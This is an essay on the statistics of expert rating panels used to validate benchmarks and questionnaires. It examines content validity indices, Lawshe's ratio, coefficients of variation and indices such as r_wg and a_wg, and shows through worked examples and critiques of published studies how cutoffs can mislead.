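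The median alone is a weak filter, because it reaches 7 if just five of the nine experts rate an item 7 or higher. Whether an item is kept also depends heavily on how disagreement is defined, and RAND has used several definitions. One requires at least one rating of 1 and one of 9. Another requires at least one rating in the bottom third of the scale and one in the top third. Analysts may also discard one highest and one lowest rating before checking for disagreement.

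Suppose that 60% of qualified experts would rate an item in the top third of the scale, 30% in the middle third and 10% in the bottom third. A random panel of nine would give the item a median in the top third 73% of the time. If a single rating in the bottom third blocks the item, it passes only 33% of the time. If the analysts first discard one extreme rating at each end, it passes 62% of the time. Discarding extremes protects a procedure from one eccentric doctor, but on a benchmark panel it could discard the rating of the only expert who had noticed a wrong answer key.

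These boundaries are conventions too, but researchers have at least tested the rating method that uses them. Coulter and colleagues report a study in which three separate panels judged the same two medical procedures, and the panels' results varied much less than individual physicians' decisions do.

### How often a panel reaches the wrong decision

A panel is a small sample of qualified experts, so even if its members judge carefully and independently, a different panel might reach a different decision. The table shows the chance that an item passes with ten raters, given the share of all qualified experts who would approve it.

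| Share of all qualified experts who would approve | Passes if 8 of 10 must approve | Passes if 9 of 10 must approve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 1% |
| 70% | 38% | 15% |
| 80% | 68% | 38% |
| 90% | 93% | 74% |

An item that only 70% of experts would approve falls short of the 0.78 standard, yet it has about a 38% chance of passing if the rule requires approval from at least 8 of 10 experts. Requiring nine approvals reduces that chance to 15% but also drops a quarter of the items that 90% of experts would approve.

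With a larger panel, the 70% item's chance of meeting the 0.78 standard falls to 24% with 20 raters and 11% with 40, while its chance of meeting the cutoff for Lawshe's ratio rises to 42% and 81%. Both results are correct, because the rules test different things. Lawshe's cutoff tests whether most experts approve, which is true of this item and easier to establish with more raters. The 0.78 standard requires a higher level of approval than the item has. The makers have to use their own judgment to decide whether 70% is good enough.

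Cutoffs based on average ratings carry the same kind of risk. The scores for a typical communication item in NICE have a standard deviation across raters of about 0.9, judging by the published mean of 4.0 for reliability and coefficient of variation of 22%. With ten raters, the standard error of the mean is then 0.9/√10, or 0.28. An item that would average 3.3 if every qualified expert rated it has about a 30% chance of scoring at least 3.5 with a panel of ten, using a normal approximation adjusted for whole-number ratings. An item with a true mean of 3.7 would fail about 19% of the time. Reducing the 30% chance to 5% would take around 60 raters.

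NICE requires an item to score at least 3.5 on each of three criteria, which makes it harder to pass by luck but easier to reject a decent item. If an item's true mean is 3.7 on all three criteria and the scores are unrelated, it passes only 53% of the time. In practice, raters who like an item probably score it well on all three criteria, which would put the figure between 53% and 81%.

The number of weak items in the final benchmark depends on how many were in the draft. Suppose 30 of 150 draft items have a true mean rating of 3.3 and the rest 4.2. About nine of the weak items would pass on a given criterion, along with nearly all the good ones, so weak items would make up roughly 7% of those kept. Makers who revise failed items and have them rated again give the weak ones another chance to pass by luck.

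These figures account only for chance in which experts are on the panel. The "true" mean is the average rating all qualified experts would give, and they could all be wrong about an item.

One way to limit the damage is to use two thresholds instead of one and have experts rate the items between them again. In *Creation and Validation of the Major Pediatric Mitochondrial Cytopathies Minimum Data Set*, El Guessabi, Belayachi and colleagues (2025) had 16 experts rate items of information that a registry of rare childhood diseases might collect. They kept items that more than 75% of the experts rated 4 or 5, dropped those that fewer than 60% rated that highly, and asked again about the rest. Under this rule, an item that 70% of all experts would support has a 25% chance of immediate acceptance and an 18% chance of rejection. Otherwise it goes to a second vote, which seems right for a borderline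 case.

### The length of the scale and the meaning of approval

Any rule that counts approvals requires a decision about which scores count as approval. Lange, Kopkow and colleagues (2020) tested how much that decision can matter in *Comparison of different rating scales for the use in Delphi studies*. In a Delphi study, people rate proposals over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. The researchers asked German patients awaiting a knee replacement to rate 19 possible goals of the operation, such as less pain or climbing stairs. Each patient rated every goal on three scales, and 87 of them did so twice, up to two weeks apart.

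Approval meant choosing "main goal" on the three-point scale, "very important" on the five-point scale, or any score from 7 to 9 on the nine-point scale. The table shows how many goals reached various levels of approval in the first survey.

| Approval required | Three-point scale | Five-point scale | Nine-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 60% | 16 | 14 | 18 |
| More than 75% | 14 | 6 | 15 |
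| More than 80% | 11 | 1 | 15 |
| More than 90% | 4 | 0 | 11 |

At the 75% cutoff that Lange and colleagues had chosen in advance, the patients approved 14, 6 or 15 goals depending on the scale. Greater strength had 93% approval on the nine-point scale and 61% on the five-point scale, although the patients' opinion of it was the same. Many presumably thought it "somewhat important", which didn't count as approval on the five-point scale but could easily have been a 7 on the nine-point scale, which did.

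The study therefore can't separate the effect of the number of points from the effects of the labels' wording or the share of the scale that counts as approval. In *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, Schifano and Niederberger (2025) make a similar point about the study and mention another in which a nine-point scale produced more consensus than a three-point one, again with more points counting as approval. The problem could be widespread, since 81% of the 287 Delphi studies in their review defined consensus as a percentage of agreement.

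Some decisions also changed between the two surveys, even though the same patients answered both and there were nearly nine times as many raters as on a typical panel. On the five-point scale, three of the 19 goals crossed the 75% cutoff in the second survey, with one falling below it and two rising above it. These raters were patients rating their own hopes for an operation, not experts judging test items, but cutoffs are calculated the same way for both.

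A benchmark maker can't solve the problem by choosing the most reliable scale length, because the research doesn't agree on one. *Methodology in core outcome set (COS) development* mentions one analysis that found nine-point scales the most reliable and another that favoured five points over ten or more. Publishing the full distribution of scores would help more. If four raters give an item a 5, four give it a 4 and two give it a 3, its I-CVI is 0.80 when 4s count toward it and 0.40 when they don't, and readers could calculate both.

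### One number for a whole set of items

Polit and Beck (2006), in *The content validity index*, found that nursing researchers were using two calculations for the content validity of a whole scale, often without saying which. One averages the items' I-CVIs, and the other, universal agreement, is the share of items that every rater approves. Halek and colleagues give 0.80 as the acceptable standard for both, although the two can differ widely.

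A striking case is the XEQ Scale, a questionnaire about how well people are served by an AI system's explanations of its decisions. Wijekoon, Wiratunga and colleagues (2024), in *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality*, had 13 specialists rate 32 draft statements for relevance. Fourteen statements met the 0.78 standard. They averaged 0.92, but universal agreement was only 0.27. (All 13 specialists approved four of the 14 statements, which is in fact 0.29.)

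Most of that gap comes from the number of raters. If each rater independently approves 92% of the items, three raters will all approve about 78% of them, and 13 raters about 34%. To reach universal agreement of 0.80, each of the 13 would have to approve more than 98% of the items. Makers who recruit a larger panel are therefore less likely to meet the standard.

The standard for the scale average is too easy to meet, because makers usually calculate the average after dropping the items with low scores. In a panel of ten, an item that meets the 0.78 standard has an I-CVI of at least 0.80. The average of the remaining items is therefore also at least 0.80, so the standard for the scale adds nothing to the standard for the items.

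Wijekoon and colleagues then lowered the item cutoff to 0.75 to try out more statements. This added four statements, each approved by 10 of the 13 specialists. The resulting 18 statements averaged 0.88, with universal agreement of 0.22. Both figures are below the standards the researchers cite (0.90 and 0.80), but they considered the average close enough to go on to a trial.

The trial gives some support to their leniency. Among 238 participants, the four statements admitted late had an average correlation of 0.81 with the total score, against 0.71 for the four that all the specialists had approved. In the Korean study by Cho and colleagues, 660 workers answered the questionnaire. The 25 items that met the 0.78 standard had an average correlation of 0.49 with the total of the other items, and the seven at 0.70 had an average of 0.47. The item that only half the raters had approved had the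 lowest correlation, 0.32. These correlations measure how well an item fits with the rest of the questionnaire, not how relevant it is, so they don't prove the raters wrong. But they give little reason to treat an item at 0.77 differently from one at 0.78.

The "item-level" index of 0.92 that Qi and colleagues report for their framework also seems to be an average. With 16 experts, a component's I-CVI on one criterion is 0.88 if 14 approve it and 0.94 if 15 do, so 0.92 must combine several criteria, several components or both. It is most likely an average over components, since the paper gives it for the framework as a whole. Such an average can hide a weak component. Nine components with 15 approvals each and a tenth with only 12 would also average 0.92, although the tenth's I-CVI of 0.75 is below the usual standard.

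### Cutoffs that don't fit the panel

Cho and colleagues set a standard of 0.78 for each item, and eight of their 33 items fell short. They kept all 33, including one at exactly 0.50, reasoning that only values below 0.50 are unacceptable. The 0.78 standard therefore had no effect on which items were kept. Keeping them all may have been reasonable, because the aim was to translate an existing questionnaire and dropping a quarter of it would have made the versions hard to compare.

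El Guessabi and colleagues also calculated Lawshe's ratio for their 16 experts, but they took their minimum of 0.33 from the wrong row of Lawshe's table, the one for a panel of 30. For 16 raters the exact minimum is 0.50, or 12 votes. With 0.33, 11 votes are enough, and an item would get at least that many about 11% of the time if every expert voted by coin toss.

The mistake is larger in the FALCON-AI scale, a questionnaire on what university teachers know about AI. *Development and Validation of a Faculty Artificial Intelligence Literacy and Competency (FALCON-AI)* (Song, Moon and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.49 as the minimum ratio for a panel of five and credits Ayre and Scally. The exact table has 1.00 for five raters. Lawshe's original table has nearly the same value for five raters and gives 0.49 for 15. With five raters, the ratio can only be 1.00, 0.60, 0.20 or negative, so a minimum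 of 0.49 allows one rater to dissent, while the exact table requires all five to agree.

Song and colleagues report an average ratio of 0.58 and note that it exceeds the cutoff of 0.49. But the cutoff applies to single items, and an average doesn't show how many of them passed. An average of 0.58 means that raters called items essential 79% of the time. The correct table requires all raters to call an item essential, so at least a fifth of the items must have fallen short, and probably many more did.

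The panel was also unusual because it consisted of four human experts and ChatGPT, which the makers added because earlier studies had often used five experts. Both cutoff tables start at five raters, so neither gives a cutoff for the four humans alone. For clarity and relevance, the makers used a three-point scale and counted the middle score, "needs minor revision", as approval. A clarity index of 0.94 could therefore occur even if raters wanted minor changes to most of the items.

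When a small panel's cutoff is too strict, enlarging the panel is better than lowering the cutoff. If five raters must be unanimous, an item that 90% of all experts would call essential fails 41% of the time. With 11 raters and the nine votes that the exact table requires, the same item fails only 9% of the time. An item decided by coin tosses passes about 3% of the time with either panel.

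## Standard deviation and coefficient of variation as measures of agreement

An average rating of 4.4 can come from ten raters who all gave an item a 4 or a 5, or from eight who gave it a 5 and two who gave it a 2. To show the difference, benchmark makers often publish a measure of spread beside the average. Qi and colleagues use the standard deviation (SD) and the coefficient of variation (CV), and readers usually take a low value of either as a sign that the raters agreed.

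$$\text{SD} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})^2}{n-1}} \qquad\qquad \text{CV} = \frac{\text{SD}}{\bar{x}}$$

Here *x<sub>i</sub>* is one rater's score, *x̄* the mean and *n* the number of raters. The SD is the typical distance of a score from the mean, in points of the rating scale. Dividing by *n* − 1 gives the sample SD, which estimates the spread among all the experts who could have sat on the panel, while dividing by *n* gives the population SD, which describes the spread within the actual panel. With ten raters, the sample SD is about 5% larger.

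Suppose ten raters score an item's neutrality from 1 to 5, and five of them give it a 5, four a 4 and one a 3. The mean is 4.4, the sample SD is 0.70, and the CV is 0.70/4.4, or 16%. If eight raters instead give it a 5 and two give it a 2, the mean is still 4.4, but the SD is 1.26 and the CV is 29%. Both statistics correctly indicate less agreement in the second panel, and they always rank panels in the same order when the means are equal. The CV becomes hard to interpret when the means differ.

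### Where the cutoffs come from

Researchers usually credit the best-known rule for interpreting the coefficient of variation (CV) to English and Kernan, who in 1976 used a Delphi study to forecast air travel and aircraft technology. In its common form, a CV of up to 0.5 counts as good agreement, one between 0.5 and 0.8 as less than satisfactory, and anything higher as poor. Cho, Park and Kang (2023), in *Metaverse for Exercise Rehabilitation*, applied all three bands when 20 Korean experts rated statements about virtual-reality treadmill training for stroke patients on a five-point scale. Every statement had a CV below 0.5, which they took as "a strong degree of consensus". *Omnichannel Strategy and Consumer Behavior in Distribution Channels* (2020) used the same 0.5 limit to justify ending its rounds.

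The history of the rule is hard to follow. Shah and Kalaian (2009), in *Which Is the Best Parametric Statistical Method For Analyzing Delphi Data?*, took it second-hand from a 2003 work by Yang. Their version has only the upper limit, with no mention of a boundary at 0.5. If the CV is above about 0.8, the researchers should reword the statement and ask again.

Health researchers have since adopted tighter limits without settling on one. Tsay, Hu and Lo (2026), in *Development of an evidence-based pressure injury prevention care bundle for home-care settings*, accept a CV of up to 0.30 and call anything below 0.20 strong agreement. Bao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for developing an evidence-based expert consensus on efficacy evaluation*, a plan for guidance on children's tic disorders, set the limit at 25% on a nine-point scale, citing its common use in earlier Delphi studies.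 *Developing a socio-ecological framework for promoting physical activity among Chinese children* (2025) and *Development of the First Value Assessment Index System for Off-Label Use* (2020) also use 25%, while *Defining a Brief Intervention for the Promotion of Psychological Well-being* (2018) uses 35%. *Development and Validation of the "Program to Promote Positive Nursing Practice Environments"* (2024) uses the strictest of these limits, 15% on a four-point scale.

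Limits this far apart can't all mark the same level of agreement. If ten raters split evenly between 3 and 4 on a four-point scale, no two differ by more than one point, but their CV is 15.1% with the sample SD, just over the strictest limit, and 14.3% with the population SD, just under it. If ten raters spread evenly over a five-point scale, two on each point, their CV is 49.7% with the sample SD. The 0.5 rule counts this as consensus, even though the raters show almost no agreement.

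Some researchers treat the CV limit as advice, which does less harm than rejecting every item that exceeds it. Bao and colleagues send an item to a meeting for discussion if at least 75% of the panel agrees with it but its CV is above 25%. The team in the socio-ecological study could keep an item that narrowly missed the limit if the experts' comments strongly supported it. *Expert consensus on the use of trazodone in patients* (2026) labelled statements with a CV above 30% "high variability", but used the percentage of experts who agreed to decide whether there was consensus.

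Qi and colleagues gave their 30% limit only for the framework. For the items they required "acceptable expert agreement", without a number.

### The case for dividing by the mean

Raters have more room to differ on a longer scale, so the SD tends to grow with the number of points. O'Neill (2017), in *An Overview of Interrater Agreement on Likert Scales for Researchers and Practitioners*, explains the CV as a way to correct for this. The CV divides the SD by the mean, which also tends to be larger on a longer scale, so the difference should roughly cancel. For example, an SD of 6 around a mean of 100 gives the same CV as an SD of 12 around a mean of 200.

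The scales cancel exactly only if both start at zero. If the ten neutrality raters had expressed the same opinions on a nine-point scale, with a 5 becoming a 9, a 4 becoming a 7 and a 3 becoming a 5, their CV would have been 18% instead of 16%. The difference is larger for poorly rated items. A mean of 2 and an SD of 1 on the five-point scale give a CV of 50%, and the same opinions on the nine-point scale give 67%.

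O'Neill adds that the CV is meant for comparing groups with widely different means, and sees little reason to use it otherwise. The NICE raters used the same five-point scale for every item, and the published averages all lie between 3.8 and 4.7, so the SD would have served Qi and colleagues at least as well. It is also easier to interpret, because an SD of 0.9 means that raters were typically about a point away from the average.

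Shah and Kalaian recommend the CV for another purpose, checking whether experts' ratings have settled between rounds. Using a survey about what engineering managers should learn, with 76 topics and 52 people who gave complete answers, they compared three statistics: the change in the CV from the second round to the third, the ratio of the two rounds' variances, and the correlation between people's ratings in the two rounds. The CV changed by less than 0.2 on every topic, which they counted as stable. On the other two statistics, 79% and 83% of the topics passed.

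They then removed three outlying topics and put the statistics on a common scale. The changes in the CV had the most symmetrical distribution across topics, with a skewness of 0.080, compared with 0.093 for the variance ratio and −0.429 for the correlation. They therefore called the CV the best procedure. The argument is weak even for judging stability. A test that every topic passes may just have a lenient limit, and the symmetry of a statistic's values across topics has no bearing on whether the raters changed their minds about any one topic.

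*Terminating Sequential Delphi Survey Data Collection* (Kalaian and Kasim, 2012) illustrates a different method with an example that also shows how badly this test can fail. Eleven imaginary experts rate a statement twice on a five-point scale. Ten change their rating, three of them by three points, and the final ratings are four 5s, three 4s, one 3, one 2 and two 1s. The CV rises from 0.40 to 0.44. The change of 0.04 is far below 0.2, so the ratings would count as stable, and 0.44 is below 0.5, so the panel would also count as having reached consensus.

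Kalaian and Kasim recommend the coefficient of variation and similar statistics only for panels of at least 30 experts. The NICE team had 16 experts for the framework and 12 for the items.

### The same opinions on a different scale

The CV depends on where a rating scale starts, which its makers choose. If the form for the neutrality item had run from 0 to 4, every score would have been one point lower. The SD would have stayed the same because the distances between the scores would not have changed, but the mean would have fallen to 3.4, raising the CV. The makers could also have asked how biased the item was instead of how neutral. A 5 would then have become a 1, again changing the mean and the CV but not the SD.

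| How the form scores the same ten opinions | Mean | SD | CV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality, from 1 to 5 | 4.4 | 0.70 | 16% |
| Neutrality, from 0 to 4 | 3.4 | 0.70 | 21% |
| Neutrality, from −2 to 2 | 1.4 | 0.70 | 50% |
| Bias, from 1 to 5 | 1.6 | 0.70 | 44% |

With a limit of 30%, the raters agree in the top two rows and disagree in the bottom two. With a limit of 20%, they agree only in the top row.

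O'Neill traces the problem to the effect of adding a constant to every score, which changes the mean but not the SD. The CV requires a ratio scale, which has no negative values and a zero that means "none". Passenger numbers and reaction times are measured on ratio scales, so it makes sense to say that two forecasts of passenger numbers differ by 10%. A neutrality rating of 4 doesn't mean twice as much neutrality as a rating of 2, and the lowest rating, 1, is only a label.

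As a result, agreement looks worse when raters give an item low ratings. Nine 5s and one 4 give a CV of 6%, while nine 1s and one 2 give a CV of 29%, even though the raters agree equally closely. Benchmark makers who drop items with a high CV will therefore tend to drop items with low averages, which would have failed the threshold for the average anyway.

The three-band rule also gives some odd verdicts. The table applies it to ten raters who use only the ends of a five-point scale.

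| Ten raters' scores | Mean | CV | Verdict under the 0.5 and 0.8 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight 5s, two 1s | 4.2 | 40% | Good agreement |
| Five 5s, five 1s | 3.0 | 70% | Less than satisfactory |
| Two 5s, eight 1s | 1.8 | 94% | Poor |

The ten raters in the middle row disagree as much as the scale allows, but their panel is classed as having better agreement than the panel below it, where eight of the ten raters agree. No panel with a mean of 3 or more can fall in the "poor" band.

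### Why a high average keeps the CV low

Raters who give an item a high average have little room to disagree, because no score can exceed the top of the scale. For any score *x* from 1 to 5, the product (*x* − 1)(5 − *x*) is zero or positive. Averaging this product over all the raters, with *m* for their mean and *σ* for the population SD, gives

$$0 \le (m-1)(5-m) - \sigma^2$$

The SD can therefore be no larger than the square root of (*m* − 1)(5 − *m*), and the largest possible CV is

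$$\text{CV}_{\max} = \frac{\sqrt{(m-1)(5-m)}}{m}$$

On a 1–5 scale, the CV for a given mean is highest when every rater gives either a 1 or a 5. This maximum is 67% at a mean of 3, 43% at 4 and 29% at 4.5. Once an item's mean is above about 4.48, its CV cannot exceed 30%, however sharply the raters disagree. The maximum can be calculated in the same way for other scales.

| Limit for the CV | Mean above which no item can exceed it, scale of 1–4 | Scale of 1–5 | Scale of 1–9 |
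|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.79 | 4.76 | 8.61 |
| 25% | 3.68 | 4.63 | 8.40 |
| 30% | 3.55 | 4.48 | 8.16 |
| 50% | 2.89 | 3.73 | 6.97 |

These means are slightly higher with the sample SD. For ten raters on a five-point scale, 4.48 becomes 4.53 and 3.73 becomes 3.83.

In *Against coefficient of variation for estimation of intraindividual variability with accuracy measures*, Golay, Fagot and Lecerf (2013) raise the same objection in research on how much a person's performance varies. Psychologists had used the CV for reaction times, which have no upper limit, and then for the percentage of correct answers, which cannot exceed 100%. Golay and colleagues use formulas and simulated data to show that the CV is unsuitable for these percentages, and propose another coefficient.

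Researchers who rely on the CV don't always account for its maximum. Kalaian and Kasim describe a large CV as one above 1, but on a five-point scale the CV can't exceed 0.89 with the population SD or 1 with the sample SD. Park, Kang and Eun (2022), in *Evaluation of expert views and considerations to develop rehabilitation sports public services*, asked 26 experts to rate statements about sports services for people with disabilities. They required a mean of at least 4.0, a score of 4 or 5 from at least 75% of the experts, and a CV below 0.50. The CV of 26 ratings with a mean of 4.0 or more can't exceed 0.44, so the CV requirement could never have excluded a statement that met the requirement for the mean.

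Tsay and colleagues had 20 experts rate 28 measures against bedsores in their final round. The mean ratings ranged from 4.90 to 5.00 out of 5, and the CVs from 0.00 to 0.06. The experts clearly agreed, since nearly all of them gave nearly every measure a 5. But the CVs add nothing to the means. With a mean of 4.90, the CV of 20 ratings can't exceed about 0.13, so every measure was bound to fall below the 0.20 limit for strong agreement.

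The maximum matters most when a single rater has found a serious fault. Nine 5s and one 1 have a mean of 4.6, a sample SD of 1.26 and a CV of 27.5%. The item passes a 30% rule, even though no ten scores with that mean could be more spread out. It fails a 25% rule only because the panel is small. If 19 raters give a 5 and one gives a 1, the CV is 19%, which Tsay and colleagues would call strong agreement.

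Ten ratings made up of one 5, five 4s, two 3s and two 2s also have a CV of 28%, with a mean of 3.5. These raters are lukewarm and mildly divided, so the benchmark's makers may want to polish the item's wording. In the nine-to-one case, they should ask the dissenter what is wrong, because no agreement index can show why a rater gave a 1. Some indices correct for the mean by comparing the spread with the largest spread possible at that mean.

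### Two kinds of spread in the NICE table

For each of NICE's 11 dimensions, Qi and colleagues report a mean, an SD and an "average CV per item" for validity, reliability and neutrality. A CV is usually the SD divided by the mean. For the validity of the communication items, the mean is 4.2 and the SD is 0.53, which would give a CV of 13%, but the reported figure is 22%.

The two columns must therefore measure different things. A CV of 22% at a mean of 4.2 implies an SD across raters of about 0.92. This is approximate, because an average of ratios isn't the ratio of the averages, but the approximation can't explain the gap. Even if every communication item had only just reached the required average of 3.5, a CV of 22% would imply an SD of 0.77. The same mismatch appears throughout the table, as these rows show.

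| Dimension and criterion | Mean | Printed SD | Average CV | SD across raters implied by the CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication, validity | 4.2 | 0.53 | 22% | 0.92 |
| Adaptive learning, validity | 4.0 | 0.40 | 25% | 1.00 |
| Observational imitation, validity | 3.8 | 0.47 | 23% | 0.87 |
| Self-consistency, validity | 4.6 | 0.13 | 12% | 0.55 |
| Observational imitation, neutrality | 4.7 | 0.23 | 12% | 0.56 |

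The printed SD is smaller than the implied SD in all 33 combinations of dimension and criterion, by a factor of about 1.7 to 4.2. Anyone who reads the printed SD as disagreement among raters will think the panel agreed much more closely than it did. For self-consistency, they would conclude that raters were typically about an eighth of a point from the average, when the typical distance was more than half a point.

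The paper doesn't explain its SD column, but the SD is probably the spread of the items' average ratings within a dimension. In that case, 0.53 means that some communication items scored well above 4.2 for validity and others well below, and it doesn't measure how far raters agreed on any item. The SD could also be the spread of the raters' averages, each taken over all the items in a dimension.

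Tsay and colleagues appear to have used that second kind of spread. In their first round, the seven measures for assessing skin had CVs between 0.07 and 0.33, but the CV reported for the group as a whole is 0.05. It comes from an SD of 0.21, which is much too small to be the spread of the seven measures' averages. It would fit the spread of the raters' personal averages, because each rater's high and low scores partly cancel out.

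If the NICE column does show the spread of item averages, it implies that several of the 12 observational imitation items only just passed on validity, which Qi and colleagues don't discuss. The 12 items average 3.8 with an SD of 0.47, and none can be below 3.5. Those figures are possible only if at least five items lie between 3.5 and about 3.8 and at least one reaches 4.4 or more. A second panel of ten could easily have failed some of the lowest-scoring items.

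The average CV can be predicted fairly well from the mean rating (the correlation is −0.90 across the 33 combinations), so the CV column is less informative than it looks. Dividing by the mean accounts for a small part of this correlation, and much of the rest is probably because ratings near the top of the scale have little room to vary. For example, the CV for the validity of the communication items (22%, with a mean of 4.2) is almost twice the CV for the neutrality of the observational imitation items (12%, with a mean of 4.7). However, the largest possible CVs at those means are about 38% and 22%, so both CVs are a little over half of their maximum.

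Neither figure is alarming. A panel might produce an SD of 0.92 around a mean of 4.2 with five 5s, two 4s and three 3s, which is ordinary disagreement about a matter of judgement. But other sets of ratings can produce the same SD, and the table doesn't show which ratings the panel gave.

### What an average over items conceals

Qi and colleagues publish one CV per dimension and criterion, averaged over at least 12 items. An average of 22% could mean that all 12 communication items had a CV of 22%, or that nine had a CV of 15% and three had a CV of 43%. In the second case, the makers should review those three items.

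The 19.11% for the framework is an even broader average, taken over three criteria as well as all the components. Qi and colleagues describe it as "substantially below the 30% threshold". But researchers normally apply such a limit to each item separately, and an average below 30% doesn't show that every component met it. If eight of ten components had a CV of 14% and the other two had 40%, the average would still be about 19%. The experts later discussed the dimensions on which they disagreed, so the team evidently knew which ones they were, but readers of the paper don't.

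A CV of 19% is fairly reassuring on a four-point scale if it is typical of the components. Nine 4s, six 3s and one 2 from 16 experts would give a CV of 18%. Comparing 19% with the 30% limit adds little, because the CV can't exceed 30% when 16 experts give a component an average rating of 3.6 or more.

### Publishing the scores themselves

O'Neill recommends reporting several agreement statistics, ideally of different types, and letting readers judge for themselves instead of applying one cutoff to one number. A benchmark's makers can also easily publish the rating panel's complete results, because the dataset is so small. A table with one row for each item and criterion, showing how many raters gave each score from 1 to 5, is enough to calculate the mean, the SD, the CV and the share of raters who approved.

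| Ten raters' scores | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary differences of opinion | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4.2 | 25% |
| One strong objection | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 4.2 | 29% |
| Two camps | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 4.2 | 29% |

The means and CVs of these three panels are nearly the same, but the makers should respond differently to the counts. They could keep the item in the top row as it is. For the middle row, they should find out why one rater objected. In the bottom row, two raters may have understood the situation differently from the other eight. NICE would need 411 such rows for its 137 items and three criteria, which would fit easily in a spreadsheet.

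Some researchers prefer the median and the interquartile range, which is the width of the middle half of the scores. *Applying real-time Delphi methods* (2021) favours them for rating scales because outliers affect them less. That is useful for discounting an eccentric opinion, but not when a panel is checking for errors. Nine 5s and one 1 have a median of 5 and an interquartile range of 0, the same as ten 5s, so these statistics would completely hide an objection that the CV only understates.

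*An exploration of the use of simple statistics to measure consensus* (Holey, Feeley and colleagues, 2007) comes closer to full reporting. For one statement, a table shows the share of participants who chose each answer in each of three rounds. In the first round, 27% strongly agreed, 55% agreed, 9% had no opinion and 9% disagreed. Everyone chose "agree" in the second round, but in the third, 25% strongly agreed, 67% agreed and 8% had no opinion. The table also gives the median, range, mean and SD for the statement's importance. The median was 4 in every round, although answers in the last round ranged from 3 to 8.

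Full counts also let readers catch mistakes. Tsay and colleagues dropped one measure, an instruction to check for swelling, after the first round because its average score was only 3.14. To stay in, a measure needed an average of at least 4.0 and a score of 4 or 5 from at least 70% of the experts. According to the same table, 80% of the experts gave the swelling measure a 4 or 5, and 65% gave it a 5. With those percentages, its average would have been at least 4.05, even if everyone else had given it a 1, and it would have met both conditions. Either the average or the percentages must be wrong, and readers would need the 21 original scores to tell whether the panel really rejected the measure.

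## Agreement indices that compare ratings with chance or with maximum disagreement

An item that nine raters score 5 and one scores 1, the worst possible score, passes the 3.5 threshold used for NICE, the 0.78 standard for the I-CVI and a 30% limit on the CV. Other indices compare the raters' disagreement with either the amount that random answers would produce or the largest amount that the scale allows. The same ten scores fail on some of these indices and get the lowest possible value on one.

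### Three indices for a single item

James, Demaree and Wolf introduced *r<sub>wg</sub>* in 1984, and O'Neill considers it arguably the most widely used index of its kind.

$$r_{wg} = 1 - \frac{s^2}{\sigma_E^2} \qquad\qquad \sigma_E^2 = \frac{A^2 - 1}{12}$$

Here *s*² is the sample variance (the square of the SD across raters) and *A* is the number of points on the scale. The reference level, *σ<sub>E</sub>*², is the variance that would result if raters were equally likely to choose each point, which is 2 on a five-point scale. Identical scores give an *r<sub>wg</sub>* of 1, and scores that vary as much as random answers give 0. Nine 5s and one 1 have a variance of 1.6, so their *r<sub>wg</sub>* is 1 − 1.6/2, or 0.2.

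The average deviation (AD) has no reference level in its formula. It is the average distance of the scores from their mean, in points of the scale:

$$AD = \frac{\sum |x_i - \bar{x}|}{n}$$

Nine of the raters are 0.4 points from the mean of 4.6 and the tenth is 3.6 points away, which gives an AD of 0.72. Burke and Dunlap suggested a maximum of *A*/6, or 0.83 on a five-point scale, so the item passes.

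Brown and Hauenstein proposed *a<sub>wg</sub>* in 2005 because a panel's mean limits how far its members can disagree. Their reference level is the largest variance possible at the observed mean:

$$a_{wg} = 1 - \frac{2s^2}{s^2_{max}} \qquad\qquad s^2_{max} = \left[(H+L)\bar{x} - \bar{x}^2 - HL\right]\frac{n}{n-1}$$

*H* and *L* are the highest and lowest points on the scale. The index is 1 when all scores are identical, 0 when the variance is half the maximum, and −1 when it equals the maximum. Nine 5s and one 1 have the largest variance possible at their mean, so their *a<sub>wg</sub>* is −1.

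| Ten raters' scores | Mean | *r<sub>wg</sub>* | AD | *a<sub>wg</sub>* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five 5s, three 4s, one 3, one 2 | 4.2 | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Six 5s, two 4s, two 2s | 4.2 | 0.24 | 0.96 | −0.06 |
| Five 5s, four 4s, one 1 | 4.2 | 0.24 | 0.80 | −0.06 |
| Eight 5s, one 4, one 1 | 4.5 | 0.19 | 0.80 | −0.66 |
| Nine 5s, one 1 | 4.6 | 0.20 | 0.72 | −1.00 |
| Five 5s, five 1s | 3.0 | −1.22 | 2.00 | −1.00 |

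The panel with nine 5s and one 1 has the highest agreement in the table when measured by the AD. This is because the AD averages the distances without squaring them, so a single large gap gets no extra weight, whereas it would in the variance. The AD is therefore a poor choice for a panel that is supposed to catch errors.

### Whether *a<sub>wg</sub>* overstates a single objection

An *a<sub>wg</sub>* of −1 misleads readers who take it as a description of the whole panel. A panel that gives nine 5s and one 1 gets the same −1 as a panel that gives five 5s and five 1s, although 36 of the 45 possible pairs of raters gave identical scores in the first panel and only 20 did in the second. The values are the same because *a<sub>wg</sub>* compares each panel only with other panels that have the same mean.

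The index is also unstable near the top of the scale. If one of the nine satisfied raters lowers a 5 to a 4, the variance rises from 1.60 to 1.61, but *a<sub>wg</sub>* improves from −1 to −0.66 because the lower mean allows a larger maximum variance.

If the dissenter gives a 2 instead of a 1, the mean rises to 4.7 and *a<sub>wg</sub>* becomes uninterpretable. The formula assumes at least one rater at each end of the scale, which is impossible for ten raters with a mean above 4.6. O'Neill calls this a modest limitation because means so close to the end of the scale usually reflect strong agreement, which is fair for most panels but not for one with nine 5s and one 2.

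An *a<sub>wg</sub>* of −1 is a useful warning, but benchmark makers could get the same warning more simply by reading the comments given with every rating of 1 or 2.

### The 0.70 rule

Researchers usually require an *r<sub>wg</sub>* of at least 0.70. O'Neill traces this cutoff to "no more than a phone call", which a 1990 article cites as a personal communication from February 1987. Lawrence James and the other inventors of the index probably never meant researchers to adopt the cutoff so widely. In *The Sources of Four Commonly Reported Cutoff Criteria*, Lance, Butts and Michels traced four popular cutoffs to their supposed origins and found that the accepted history of each was only partly true.

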